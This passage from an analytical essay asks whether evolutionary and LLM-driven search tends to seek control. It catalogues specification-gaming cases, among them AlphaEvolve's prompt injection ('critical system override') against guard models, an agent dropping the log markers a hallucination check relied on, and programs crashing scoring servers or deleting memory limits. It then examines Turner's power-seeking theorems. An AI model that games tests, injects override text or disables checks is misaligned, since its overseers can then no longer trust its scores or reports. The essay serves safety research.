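where ω is how fast the part vibrates, in radians per second, and Δt is the length of the step. When ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by only 0.1% in ten steps. When it is 0.5, the energy grows more than ninefold. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly and swam at impossible speeds.

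A later simulator, used by Nick Cheney and colleagues, took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved with so few cells that their lowest ones sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back up, and the creatures vibrated across the floor.

These creatures did gain a resource, energy that no simulated muscle had supplied. But they used it to move, which the score rewarded, and no other creature had less energy because of it.

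Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play Atari video games. In each round, their program made 798 random variations of one network, let each play a game, and combined the 50 with the highest game scores into the next network. In Q\*bert, a character hops between platforms and avoids enemies. One evolved player finished the first level in an order that triggered a bug nobody had reported before. The game didn't advance to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the player collected points until time ran out. It reached nearly a million points, when the previous best was around 24,000. In another exploit, the player lured an enemy into jumping off the edge with it. The player earned points for killing the enemy without losing a life, so it did this over and over.

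Both are score exploits. The second one does destroy an opponent, but the game awards points for that.

This experiment also gives a rough idea of how often exploits occur. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on each of eight games and reported bugs in only one game, Q\*bert. Only one of the three Q\*bert networks scored very high, averaging 263,242 points over 30 test games with a standard deviation of 433,050. If each of its games ended near zero or near a million points, about a quarter of them triggered the bug. The best of three networks trained on the same game with a different evolution strategy averaged 12,775 points.

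### Deleted answers and crashed opponents

In the GenProg experiment with the deleted answer files, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output in those files. Once the files were gone, no candidate lost points for wrong output. But if the experimenters had restored the files before running each candidate, only programs that deleted them would have scored perfectly without making the repair, and the deletion would probably have spread.

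In another GenProg project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use. Some evolved programs slept forever, so they never reached the limit. They exploited the fitness function by using less processor time than the job required, which is the opposite of hoarding resources.

A clearer attack on a rival came from a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Students entered programs in a tournament of noughts and crosses, played on an infinite board with five in a row needed to win. One entry, a neural network that could choose squares at enormous distances, evolved to place a mark extremely far away at the start of the game. This won many games because its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

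If an opponent stores the board as a grid, a move a million squares away along both axes requires a grid of a trillion squares. At one byte per square, that takes a terabyte of memory. A program that stores just the occupied squares in a list would need one more entry. The network only had to produce a large number, and it had no representation of memory or of its opponents' code.

This is a control-seeking outcome, because the network won by disabling its rivals. But the students had selected for defeating rivals, much as in Core War, even though they hadn't foreseen this method.

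### A heuristic that took credit for others' work

The closest thing to a takeover under an unrelated criterion comes from EURISKO, which was not a standard genetic algorithm. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Heuristics could create and modify other heuristics, so the variants were much less random than in the circuit experiments. Each heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000 based on how useful it had been. Other things being equal, the program gave priority to heuristics with higher worth.

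EURISKO also recorded the creator of each concept. At first this was always Lenat, but as the journalist George Johnson describes, the recorded creator was increasingly the heuristic that had produced the concept.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat looked into why and found that whenever a new conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

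H59 corrupted the records used to judge it, and its high worth gave it priority over other heuristics. That makes it both a score exploit and a control-seeking outcome. H59 met the criterion of usefulness by writing one more name in a list, which required no food, territory or desire for credit. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. The eventual solution was a small section of protected code that heuristics couldn't modify.

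Other products of the same search worked against their own survival. One heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated, and EURISKO chose it as one of the first to eliminate. EURISKO also found a way to overwrite basic data in the programming language it ran on, which destroyed its working environment and gained it nothing.

### Sorting the cases

The collection by Lehman and colleagues contains 32 anecdotes. One can sort them by asking three questions in order, and placing each anecdote under the first question that gets a yes:

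1. Did the product disable a rival or an evaluator, or mislead one by sending false signals or behaving differently under test?
2. Did it gain energy, memory or processor time beyond what the set-up was meant to supply or the task needed?
3. Did it earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure?

Where an anecdote describes several outcomes, as the one about GenProg does, the outcome closest to control decides.

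| Result | Number | Anecdotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interfered with a rival or evaluator | 5 | GenProg, noughts and crosses, signalling robots, Tierra, Ofria's programs |
| Gained outside resources without interfering | 3 | Sims's swimmers and jumpers, Cheney's vibrating robots, bloated programs |
| Only exploited the score | 9 | Falling creatures, Krcah's jumpers, Q\*bert, alternating eaters, aircraft brakes, wall-climbing robots, a lens, carbon atoms, rock layers |
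| None of these | 15 | Unexpected but valid solutions, evolved art and design, parallels with biology |

The programs in Tierra also captured processors, so four anecdotes involve outside resources in all.

Two of the five cases of interference involved misleading signals or behaviour without disabling anything. In Ofria's case, programs stopped copying themselves during a test. In the other case, experimenters rewarded small robots for finding food and avoiding poison. Some robots came to treat a blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine blue lights beside the poison.

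In the other three cases, a product of the search did stop a rival or evaluator from working. But Tierra's programs had no task apart from copying themselves, and the noughts-and-crosses network had to beat opponents. GenProg is therefore the only one of the 32 anecdotes in which a product disabled something under a criterion unrelated to rivals or survival. EURISKO, which isn't in the collection, is a second case if corrupting a record counts as disabling a check.

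A different rule would change the numbers slightly. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected that the arm could only push a box around. The search found movements that struck the box hard enough to force the gripper open, so that it could grasp the box. The arm did its assigned task and attacked no rival or evaluator, so it belongs in the last row under the current rule. Under a rule based on whether restrictions hold, it might count as a sixth case of interference.

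Bloat deserves more attention than the other resource cases because researchers saw it repeatedly when they evolved computer programs. The programs kept accumulating code, most of which did nothing, until they used so much memory and processor time that the search became extremely slow.

Useless code can protect a program's offspring from harmful changes. Suppose a program has 20 instructions that matter, and each offspring gets one random change, however long the program is. Without useless code, every change hits an instruction that matters. With 80 useless instructions added, only 20% of changes do, so the other 80% of offspring work exactly as well as their parent. Longer programs then spread even though their scores are no higher.

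So even in a genetic algorithm, selection doesn't depend only on the fitness function. Candidates also differ in how reliably they pass on their scores to their offspring, and this can favour traits that no engineer asked for. Bloat is the best evidence in the collection for a tendency to use more resources. But the extra memory gives a program no influence over anything, and the growth depends on how the algorithm modifies programs.

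### Bostrom's argument from blind search

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to people who hoped to make AI safe by building tools without goals of their own. He argued that such a tool might still have to search for solutions, and that a powerful search could find a harmful one that nobody intended. He used evolved circuits to show how far a mindless search can depart from what its designers expect. *Animals vs Robots*, published by How We Get To Next, notes that Bostrom alludes to the evolved radio.

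One participant in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, took the argument to be that a strong enough search process "is more or less a goal". Others disagreed. One pointed out that a route planner can be said to have a goal, but only about the pixels on a screen. Another thought the danger came from flexible planning towards a goal, so calling every process goal-directed explained little. A third suggested that a search might find a solution that is itself an agent, with goals different from those of the search.

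The circuits support the first step of Bostrom's argument, since the searches found designs that engineers hadn't imagined. They are weaker support for the step from unexpected designs to dangerous ones, because Thompson's circuit performed its task and the radio caused no harm.

The aircraft brakes are a better example of danger. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. The search almost immediately found solutions that applied enormous force. The simulator couldn't store numbers that large, so they rolled over to zero and it recorded no stress. If someone had installed that software on a real carrier, it could have killed people. So a search can produce something dangerous without an agent in it, as Bostrom claimed. But the brakes gained no power. They were dangerous because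 the simulator miscalculated the force, and they could hurt someone only if a person installed them.

GenProg shows that waiting to inspect the result doesn't always prevent damage. The search had to run each candidate to score it, and the files disappeared during one of those runs. A search that only calculates the properties of a lens can't cause damage in this way before anyone uses its answer.

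### How much the count can tell us

The share of interference cases, 5 out of 32, is weak evidence of how often such outcomes arise, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. They don't know how many ordinary runs there were for each surprising one. That number is also hard to find in published papers, because researchers usually fix the problem and report only the final, successful experiment.

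Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. That is plausible, but most of the surprises they collected don't involve control. The collection may even exaggerate the share that do, since a program that deletes its own test is more interesting to report than a lens 20 metres thick.

On the other hand, most of the candidates had no opportunity to interfere. A lens design can't crash a rival or delete a file, so the fact that it never did is not evidence against the tendency claim. A fair estimate would exclude such runs and count those in which candidates could have gained by interfering but never did. A collection of surprising results is unlikely to include those runs.

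In most of the engineered cases, a single flaw in the score or the simulator explains the result, and removing the flaw solves the problem. One experiment was meant to evolve networks that could learn which foods were poisonous, but it always alternated food with poison, so the networks that evolved simply ate every other item. Putting the items in random order stopped this.

Fixing one exploit sometimes led to another. Physicists working with William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. They changed the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Krcah and Ofria also needed more than one attempt to fix their exploits. These cases suggest that a search will often find another flaw after the first is fixed. But the later exploits were no closer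 to gaining control than the earlier ones. When Krcah changed the score, the search produced somersaulting poles instead of motionless towers, and neither took anything from another creature or damaged the test.

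## Evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variants

Most of the engineered searches described so far changed their candidates at random. In a newer kind of evolutionary search, a language model reads the better programs and writes new versions of them, as one did for Kumar and colleagues' Core War programs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported several cases in which such searches exploited or disabled their own tests. The tasks had nothing to do with survival, but the language models learned from human writing, which includes much about how to cheat on tests.

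### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It works in a loop:

1. A user supplies a few simple programs, which go into a store.
2. The system picks some of the better programs in the store and puts them in a prompt, along with a description of the problem and any advice from the user.
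3. A language model writes a modified program.
4. An evaluator, which is ordinary code that the user usually supplies, runs the new program for a limited time and gives it a score.
5. The program joins the store. If its score is high, it is likely to appear in later prompts.

One example is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. A traditional search would add or remove one link at a time. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that produces networks. That program is usually a search too, and might have 100 seconds to improve on the best network so far. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidate networks.

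Language models change programs differently than random mutation does. If a program computes an average with the code "total / count", changing one character at random will usually stop it from running. A language model could replace the average with a median, which takes many coordinated changes, because it has learned from a lot of code that computes medians.

The prompt also describes what the evaluator rewards, and the language model writes changes meant to improve the score. So although selection has no goal, the model that writes the variants is given a description of one.

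### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's tests

Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. It happened on the first problem they tried. AlphaEvolve had to suggest a function f that made the smallest value of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, for t between 0 and 1,

as large as possible relative to the square of the area under f. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. The scoring code estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could suggest any function it liked. It always eventually suggested a very irregular one that took advantage of the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

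A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging the curve's height at ten fixed points. If the curve is zero except for a spike at each of those points, 1 high and 0.001 wide, the true area is 0.01, but the program's estimate is 1.

In a later experiment, the evolved programs could themselves call language models. The programs earned 1,000 units for each hidden mathematical function they identified. They could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at one point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. Early programs asked whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. Later ones phrased their questions so that the oracle sometimes repeated the formula in its answer, and the best programs made this happen fastest.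 Georgiev and colleagues responded by restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no".

The most elaborate exploit arose in a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. A program can ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

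AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards often got convoluted questions wrong. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed "prompt injection", which means giving a model text that overrides its instructions. "We attack the framework of the simulation itself," it wrote. A question that began with a system error message and an order to be truthful earned $103, and one with a "critical system override" message earned the full $110.

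### Disabled checks and deleted limits

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies evolution to the program that does the rewriting. The search began with an archive of one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, an agent from the archive used records of its own performance to modify its code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on a standard software test had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents, and the underlying language model stayed the same.

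Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce hallucinated tool use. An agent's language model sometimes wrote, for example, that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, they had the agents' code add special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool. Each agent tried three software problems. On each, it could earn one point for not hallucinating and, if it earned that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model.

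One agent averaged 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements, such as removing hallucinated tool use from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had stopped adding the markers to the log, although it was instructed not to change them. The check found nothing, presumably because the model had no markers to imitate. The hallucinations still continued.

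It isn't clear that the model intended to defeat the check. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a "structured format", which could be ordinary tidying. Selection would favour the change either way, because the score depended only on the result. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents in this run, and they report that such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see that code.

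*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more direct case of interference. AlphaEvolve sometimes favoured candidates that crashed the servers used in scoring, because the metric counted a missing response as a success.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve on ten problems in computer systems research. One problem was to spread a large AI model's "experts", the parts that handle different inputs, evenly across processors. One program achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. Another problem was to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud data centres. One program cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data.

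A third problem was to decide which AI models should run on which processors. One program deleted the variable that held the processors' memory limit. This caused an error, which the program caught before continuing without the limit.

The last two exploits happened when the language model could rewrite the whole file. The systems can instead allow only limited edits to a marked section of code, which can prevent the model from changing the memory limit, for example. Cheng and colleagues found that whole-file rewriting made reward hacking, their term for score exploits, significantly more frequent and more subtle. They don't give counts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

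### Which cases involved control

The three questions used to sort the older anecdotes give this result:

| What the program did | Reported by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested a function that the scoring code measured wrongly | Georgiev and colleagues | Only exploited the score |
| Gave most experts zero weight | Cheng and colleagues | Only exploited the score |
| Left out some of the data | Cheng and colleagues | Only exploited the score |
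| Deleted the memory limit | Cheng and colleagues | Gained a simulated resource |
| Got the oracle to reveal the answer | Georgiev and colleagues | Interfered with the test |
| Overrode the guards' instructions | Georgiev and colleagues | Interfered with the test |
| Removed the log markers | Zhang and colleagues | Interfered with the test |
| Crashed the scoring servers | Kramár and colleagues | Interfered with the test |

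The oracle and the guards are borderline cases because they took part in the test but did not assign the scores. The log markers and the crashed servers are clear cases of interference under criteria unrelated to rivals or survival. Among the 32 older anecdotes, only GenProg was one. But researchers had again chosen these examples because they were striking, so the proportion in the table doesn't measure how often such interference occurs.

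None of these programs gained real processor time or access to another machine. Deleting the memory limit let a program plan as if the processors had more memory, but only in a simulator.

In the closest case of using more computing power, the agents evolved by Zhang and colleagues came to make several attempts at each problem and to use another call to a language model to pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues welcomed this as an improvement. Someone who believes in instrumental convergence would expect it, since extra computation helps with many kinds of problem. But the agents used the computation on their assigned task, and nobody else lost anything. They also ran in isolated environments with strict time limits, so we can't tell whether they would have used much more if they could.

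### The one measured rate

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, happened to measure how often one exploit appeared. They compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks. Each strategy had 40 separate runs per task, and each run produced 200 programs. One task was to put 100 database transactions in an order that let them finish quickly. The score was

1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

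The evaluator checked each schedule for repeated transactions but not for missing ones. The best program from the EvoX strategy scheduled every transaction, took 227 units of time over three sets of 100, and scored 4,386. In 2 of the 40 runs of a second strategy, AdaEvolve, a program scheduled one transaction from each set and skipped the other 99. The best of these took 46 units of time and scored 21,277. The best program from a third strategy, OpenEvolve, dropped about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973.

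The extreme exploit appeared in 5% of AdaEvolve's runs. With only 40 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%. The published details cover only the best programs, so milder versions may have been more common. Studies of this kind often report only one to three runs. A random sample of three of these 40 runs would have had about a 15% chance of including one with the extreme exploit.

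This is a rate for score exploits, not for control-seeking, because skipping transactions gives a program no control over anything. It also comes from one flawed evaluator and one small language model, GPT-5 mini. Current models are much stronger and may find such flaws more often or avoid exploiting them.

### Selection or the language model

The guard puzzle is good evidence that the language model supplied the trick. People had written about prompt injection before AlphaEvolve used it, and the model referred to it by name. Random mutation could in principle produce the words "critical system override", but it would take an extremely long time.

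The effect of hiding the checking code also suggests that the model was responsible for much of what the search found. Random mutation doesn't use the test's code, so hiding it would make no difference. Random mutation couldn't use advice either, but AlphaEvolve did. On one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues told it that a much better construction of a certain size was possible, without describing the construction. AlphaEvolve immediately did better than it had without the hint, and it eventually matched that size.

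Many of the legitimate solutions drew on human knowledge too. Cheng and colleagues describe a program that chose the number of copies of each expert using a method once used to divide seats in the US Congress among the states. In another case, the search started from random schedules and arrived at a published scheduling algorithm. The researchers think the paper describing it was probably in the model's training data.

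Better models also need less search. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, but Georgiev and colleagues compared two models within AlphaEvolve on the same problem, and the cheaper one needed about twice as many calls.

Other researchers have questioned how much evolution adds. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gideoni, Risi and Gal as showing that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems. Pelleriti's team recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks. The final best program was typically only six rewrites from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming-contest tasks, and most of the other rewrites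 were dead ends.

The most common kind of edit adjusted numbers in the program, such as step sizes. Changes to a program's overall design were less common but more likely than other edits to raise the score. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same program's lineage had deleted.

Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on math problems and tuned only the numbers in them, using a standard statistical method and just 24 evaluations. In 13 of the 15 cases where they could compare the results, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. On one problem, the full run scored 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of that run scored 0.886. So in these cases ordinary tuning could do most of what the later rounds of evolution did, though it still needed a program that the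 earlier rounds had produced.

They also tried to repeat 36 of the improvements by giving a language model each original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but its new programs typically earned 76% of the original score. This suggests that many improvements didn't depend on one lucky rewrite. It doesn't show what the model could have done alone, because the prompts contained programs that had already survived selection.

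Oved and colleagues also asked whether to use a fixed budget for more separate runs or for longer ones. The answer varied a lot. When placing AI models on processors with a tenth of the full budget, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds, while EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds. AdaEvolve reached its best transaction score, which came from the exploit, within 40 rounds, so finding the exploit didn't take a long history of selection.

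Selection still seems to matter for refining a trick and building on it, even when the model thought of it first. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive, in which each new agent came from the latest working one. It did worse than the full system because one bad modification made later improvements harder. In the guard puzzle, the model had proposed prompt injection by the time the average was around $94, but finding the wording that earned $110 took several more rounds of scoring and rewriting.

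This makes these systems poor examples of search without an agent. Whether a language model wants a high score is debatable, but its prompt describes the goal, and in the guard puzzle the model wrote out a plan to reach it by attacking the simulation. Critics such as LeCun and Boudry could reply that the model learned the trick from people. The cases are weak evidence that search alone produces control-seeking, but they do support a practical warning to developers, since a test can fail in the same way wherever the trick came from.

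### The missing control experiment

To separate the two contributions, an experimenter could give the same language model, starting program and evaluator to three groups, with the same number of calls to the model in each:

- In the independent group, the model always rewrites the starting program and never sees earlier attempts.
- In the neutral group, the model rewrites earlier programs chosen at random, regardless of their scores.
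- In the evolution group, the model rewrites earlier programs chosen for their high scores.

The experimenter would then count new exploits, meaning those in programs whose parents had none. Counting every program with an exploit would be misleading, because selection can turn one exploit into hundreds of copies. Checking only the best program from each group would also be misleading, because keeping the best of thousands of independent programs is itself a form of selection and would pick out a high-scoring exploit if even one existed.

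If new exploits were equally common in all three groups, the model would be supplying them and evolution would only be spreading them. If they were more common in the evolution group than in the neutral one, selection would be steering the search towards them. This could plausibly happen in the transaction task, where dropping a few transactions raises the score a little and dropping more raises it further, so selection could lead from a small omission to skipping 99 out of 100.

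Oved and colleagues came close to running this experiment. Their graphs include a reference line for the best of many programs written without evolution, but they don't report how many of those programs skipped transactions. AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced 8,000 programs, and two of the runs found the extreme exploit. If the model writes such a program once in every 4,000 independent attempts, 8,000 attempts would produce two on average, and evolution would not have made the exploit any more frequent. At a rate of one in a million, evolution would be the main reason the exploit appeared.

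Even that would only measure cheating in general. To test for power-seeking, the experimenter would need a task with two loopholes that are equally easy to find and worth the same score, one that merely fools the scoring code and one that takes processor time from other programs. If evolved programs used the second loophole more often than independently written ones did, that would be evidence that selection itself favours control.

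## Theorems about power-seeking that do not assume an optimal agent

The tendency claim is about most selection criteria, but an experimenter can try only a few. Mathematical proofs can sometimes cover most criteria at once, though only in a very simple world. The best-known proofs of this kind come from Turner and several co-authors, whose first theorems were about agents that always choose optimally. A later theorem comes closer to the claim about search because it covers many other ways of choosing, some of which involve no goal at all.

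### What Turner and colleagues proved in 2021

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, describes the world as a finite set of states. At each step an agent earns a reward that depends only on its current state, and takes an action that determines its next state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward.

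Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains that they defined the power of a state s as the agent's ability to earn reward from then on, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward an optimal policy earns starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

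Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it earns that state's reward forever, and its power is 0.5. An agent that can move to any of k states and stay there will pick the one with the highest reward. Its power is k/(k + 1), which is 0.67 for two states and 0.9 for nine.

The main result compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If everything the agent could do after the first action has a counterpart after the second, then the second is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the first. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

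Genetic algorithms and neural network training often miss the best solution, so the 2021 theorems, which assume an optimal agent, don't directly cover either.

### Pac-Man and the six arrangements

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. Its main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game at either a cherry or an apple.

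Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers, and the table shows what three rules would pick under each. The maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility and the minimiser picks the lowest. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks | Satisficer's chance of death |
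| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Apple | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Cherry | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Death | 0% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Death | 0% |

Survival is the best outcome in four of the six arrangements, and death is best in the other two. The minimiser, which tries to do as badly as possible, also survives in four of the six. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive, and in two arrangements it always survives. So the tendency to survive doesn't come from choosing well.

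### Retargetability and the counting proof

The utilities are a parameter, an input that someone can change without changing the rule that uses it. Turner and Tadepalli call the set of all rearrangements of a parameter its orbit, so the table lists one orbit with six members. They write p(B | θ) for the probability that a rule chooses an outcome in the set B when its parameter is θ. Here A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. A parameter favours B if p(B | θ) is greater than p(A | θ).

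A rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry is such a rearrangement for the maximiser.

A rule is *multiply retargetable*, with multiple n, if there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

1. Each of them turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
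2. The results are parameters that the rule can accept.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same result, even when they start from different parameters that favour A.

Theorem 3.6 states that if a rule meets these conditions, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit favour B as favour A.

To prove this, suppose m parameters in an orbit favour A. Applying the first rearrangement to them gives m parameters that favour B, all different because a rearrangement can be undone. Each further rearrangement gives another m, and by the third condition none of these has already been counted. The n rearrangements together give n × m different parameters that favour B, so the orbit contains at least that many.

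For Pac-Man, the parameters that favour death are (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), in the order death, cherry, apple. Swapping death with the cherry gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping death with the apple gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four are all different, so n is 2 and at least twice as many parameters favour survival as favour death.

The third condition prevents the list from counting the same parameter twice. For example, a rule could pick death for (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 5), and survival for the other three orderings. Both swaps turn every parameter that favours death into one that favours survival. The six results are only three different parameters, each counted twice, so the parameters that favour survival don't outnumber those that favour death by two to one. Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example.

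They also prove that any rule that considers only the expected utilities of the available outcomes is retargetable, provided that B contains n copies of A. A copy of A is A with its outcomes relabelled, for example with the cherry in place of death. Having more options isn't enough. Suppose that if Pac-Man went right, he could pick a fruit but would have only a 70% chance of getting it, and would otherwise get the other fruit. He would still have two options on the right and one on the left. But with utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a maximiser would now choose death in four of the six arrangements. When death is worth 9, for example, the best gamble is worth only 7. The theorem therefore requires that the agent can reliably bring about the outcomes in the larger set.

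### Rules that escape the theorem

Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" rule that always picks death, whatever the utilities are. Because it picks death in all six arrangements, it isn't retargetable, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a system that could only do one harmless thing, but such a system would be much less useful than one that people could direct to different tasks.

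An algorithm can also be hard to retarget because it is not capable enough. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player starts in one room of a temple and collects items in many others. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015 that never learned to leave the first room. No change to the rewards for items in other rooms could make it leave, because it never found those items. An algorithm that explores better can find a sword in another room. It might stay in the first room if a key there is worth more than the sword, but swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

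The parameter need not be a goal. In another of their examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the rule picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes death into survival, so the rule is retargetable with n = 5, even though nothing in it represents a preference for living.

### Genetic algorithms and natural selection

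Turner and Tadepalli don't discuss evolution, so applying their definitions to it goes beyond what they proved. In a genetic algorithm, the fitness function is a natural choice for the parameter, and the outcome is the candidate the search produces. Engineers can redirect such a search, as Krcah did when he changed the score for his jumping creatures and got somersaulting poles instead of towers.

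However, the theorem counts rearrangements of the scores, and most of those look nothing like a fitness function an engineer would write. Thompson's circuits were strings of 1,800 bits, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. Rearranging their scores at random would destroy any connection between a circuit's score and the scores of similar circuits. A genetic algorithm depends on that connection to make the offspring of good candidates better than average. Without it, the algorithm would do about as well as testing random circuits. A search that engineers can redirect between sensible tasks may therefore not be retargetable over the whole orbit, and someone would have to check this for each algorithm.

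One would also have to show that the set of control-seeking outcomes contains copies of the set of other outcomes. Thompson's chip had no memory to seize and no rival to disable. Harmless outcomes made up the larger set, so the same counting argument would have favoured harmless circuits.

Natural selection has only one criterion, copying success, which already includes the ability to acquire resources, so there is no range of goals to count over. An engineer could choose to give the top score to a program that does nothing, but nobody can make a sterile mouse have the most descendants. Varying the environment instead of the goal doesn't fit the theorem either. It can change what spreads, as the inhibitor in Spiegelman's tubes did with RNA, but it can also change which organisms are possible, while the theorem keeps the set of outcomes fixed. Biology is therefore not an instance of the theorem,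 and selfish chromosomes and parasites neither confirm nor refute it.

### A random chooser also "seeks power"

A rule that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time, only because there are two fruits and one ghost. Survival is more likely than death in all six arrangements, so this rule satisfies the theorem too.

This helps the claim about search in one respect, because a tendency that appears in random choice can't depend on wanting anything. But it also makes the result less alarming. Turner and Tadepalli call Pac-Man's survival power-seeking because a dead agent has no options left. In ordinary language, someone who seeks power keeps trying when others get in the way. If a wall blocked the path to the right, the random chooser would pick from the remaining options. Pac-Man also takes nothing from anyone by staying alive to eat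 a cherry, so his survival isn't a control-seeking outcome either.

The random chooser in *Montezuma's Revenge* picks a final screen at random and then follows a policy that gets there. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. If reaching a screen took ten correct choices, each between two moves, a player that moved at random would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. So in a long game, the random chooser has no preference about where to end up, but it still needs a policy that can reach the screen it picks.

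One of the rules that satisfies the theorem is already a simple form of selection. It draws k outcomes at random and keeps the best, much as many genetic algorithms choose parents. Increasing k makes the search stronger. For Pac-Man, the chance of ending in death is:

| Number of draws | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
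| 2 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 33% |

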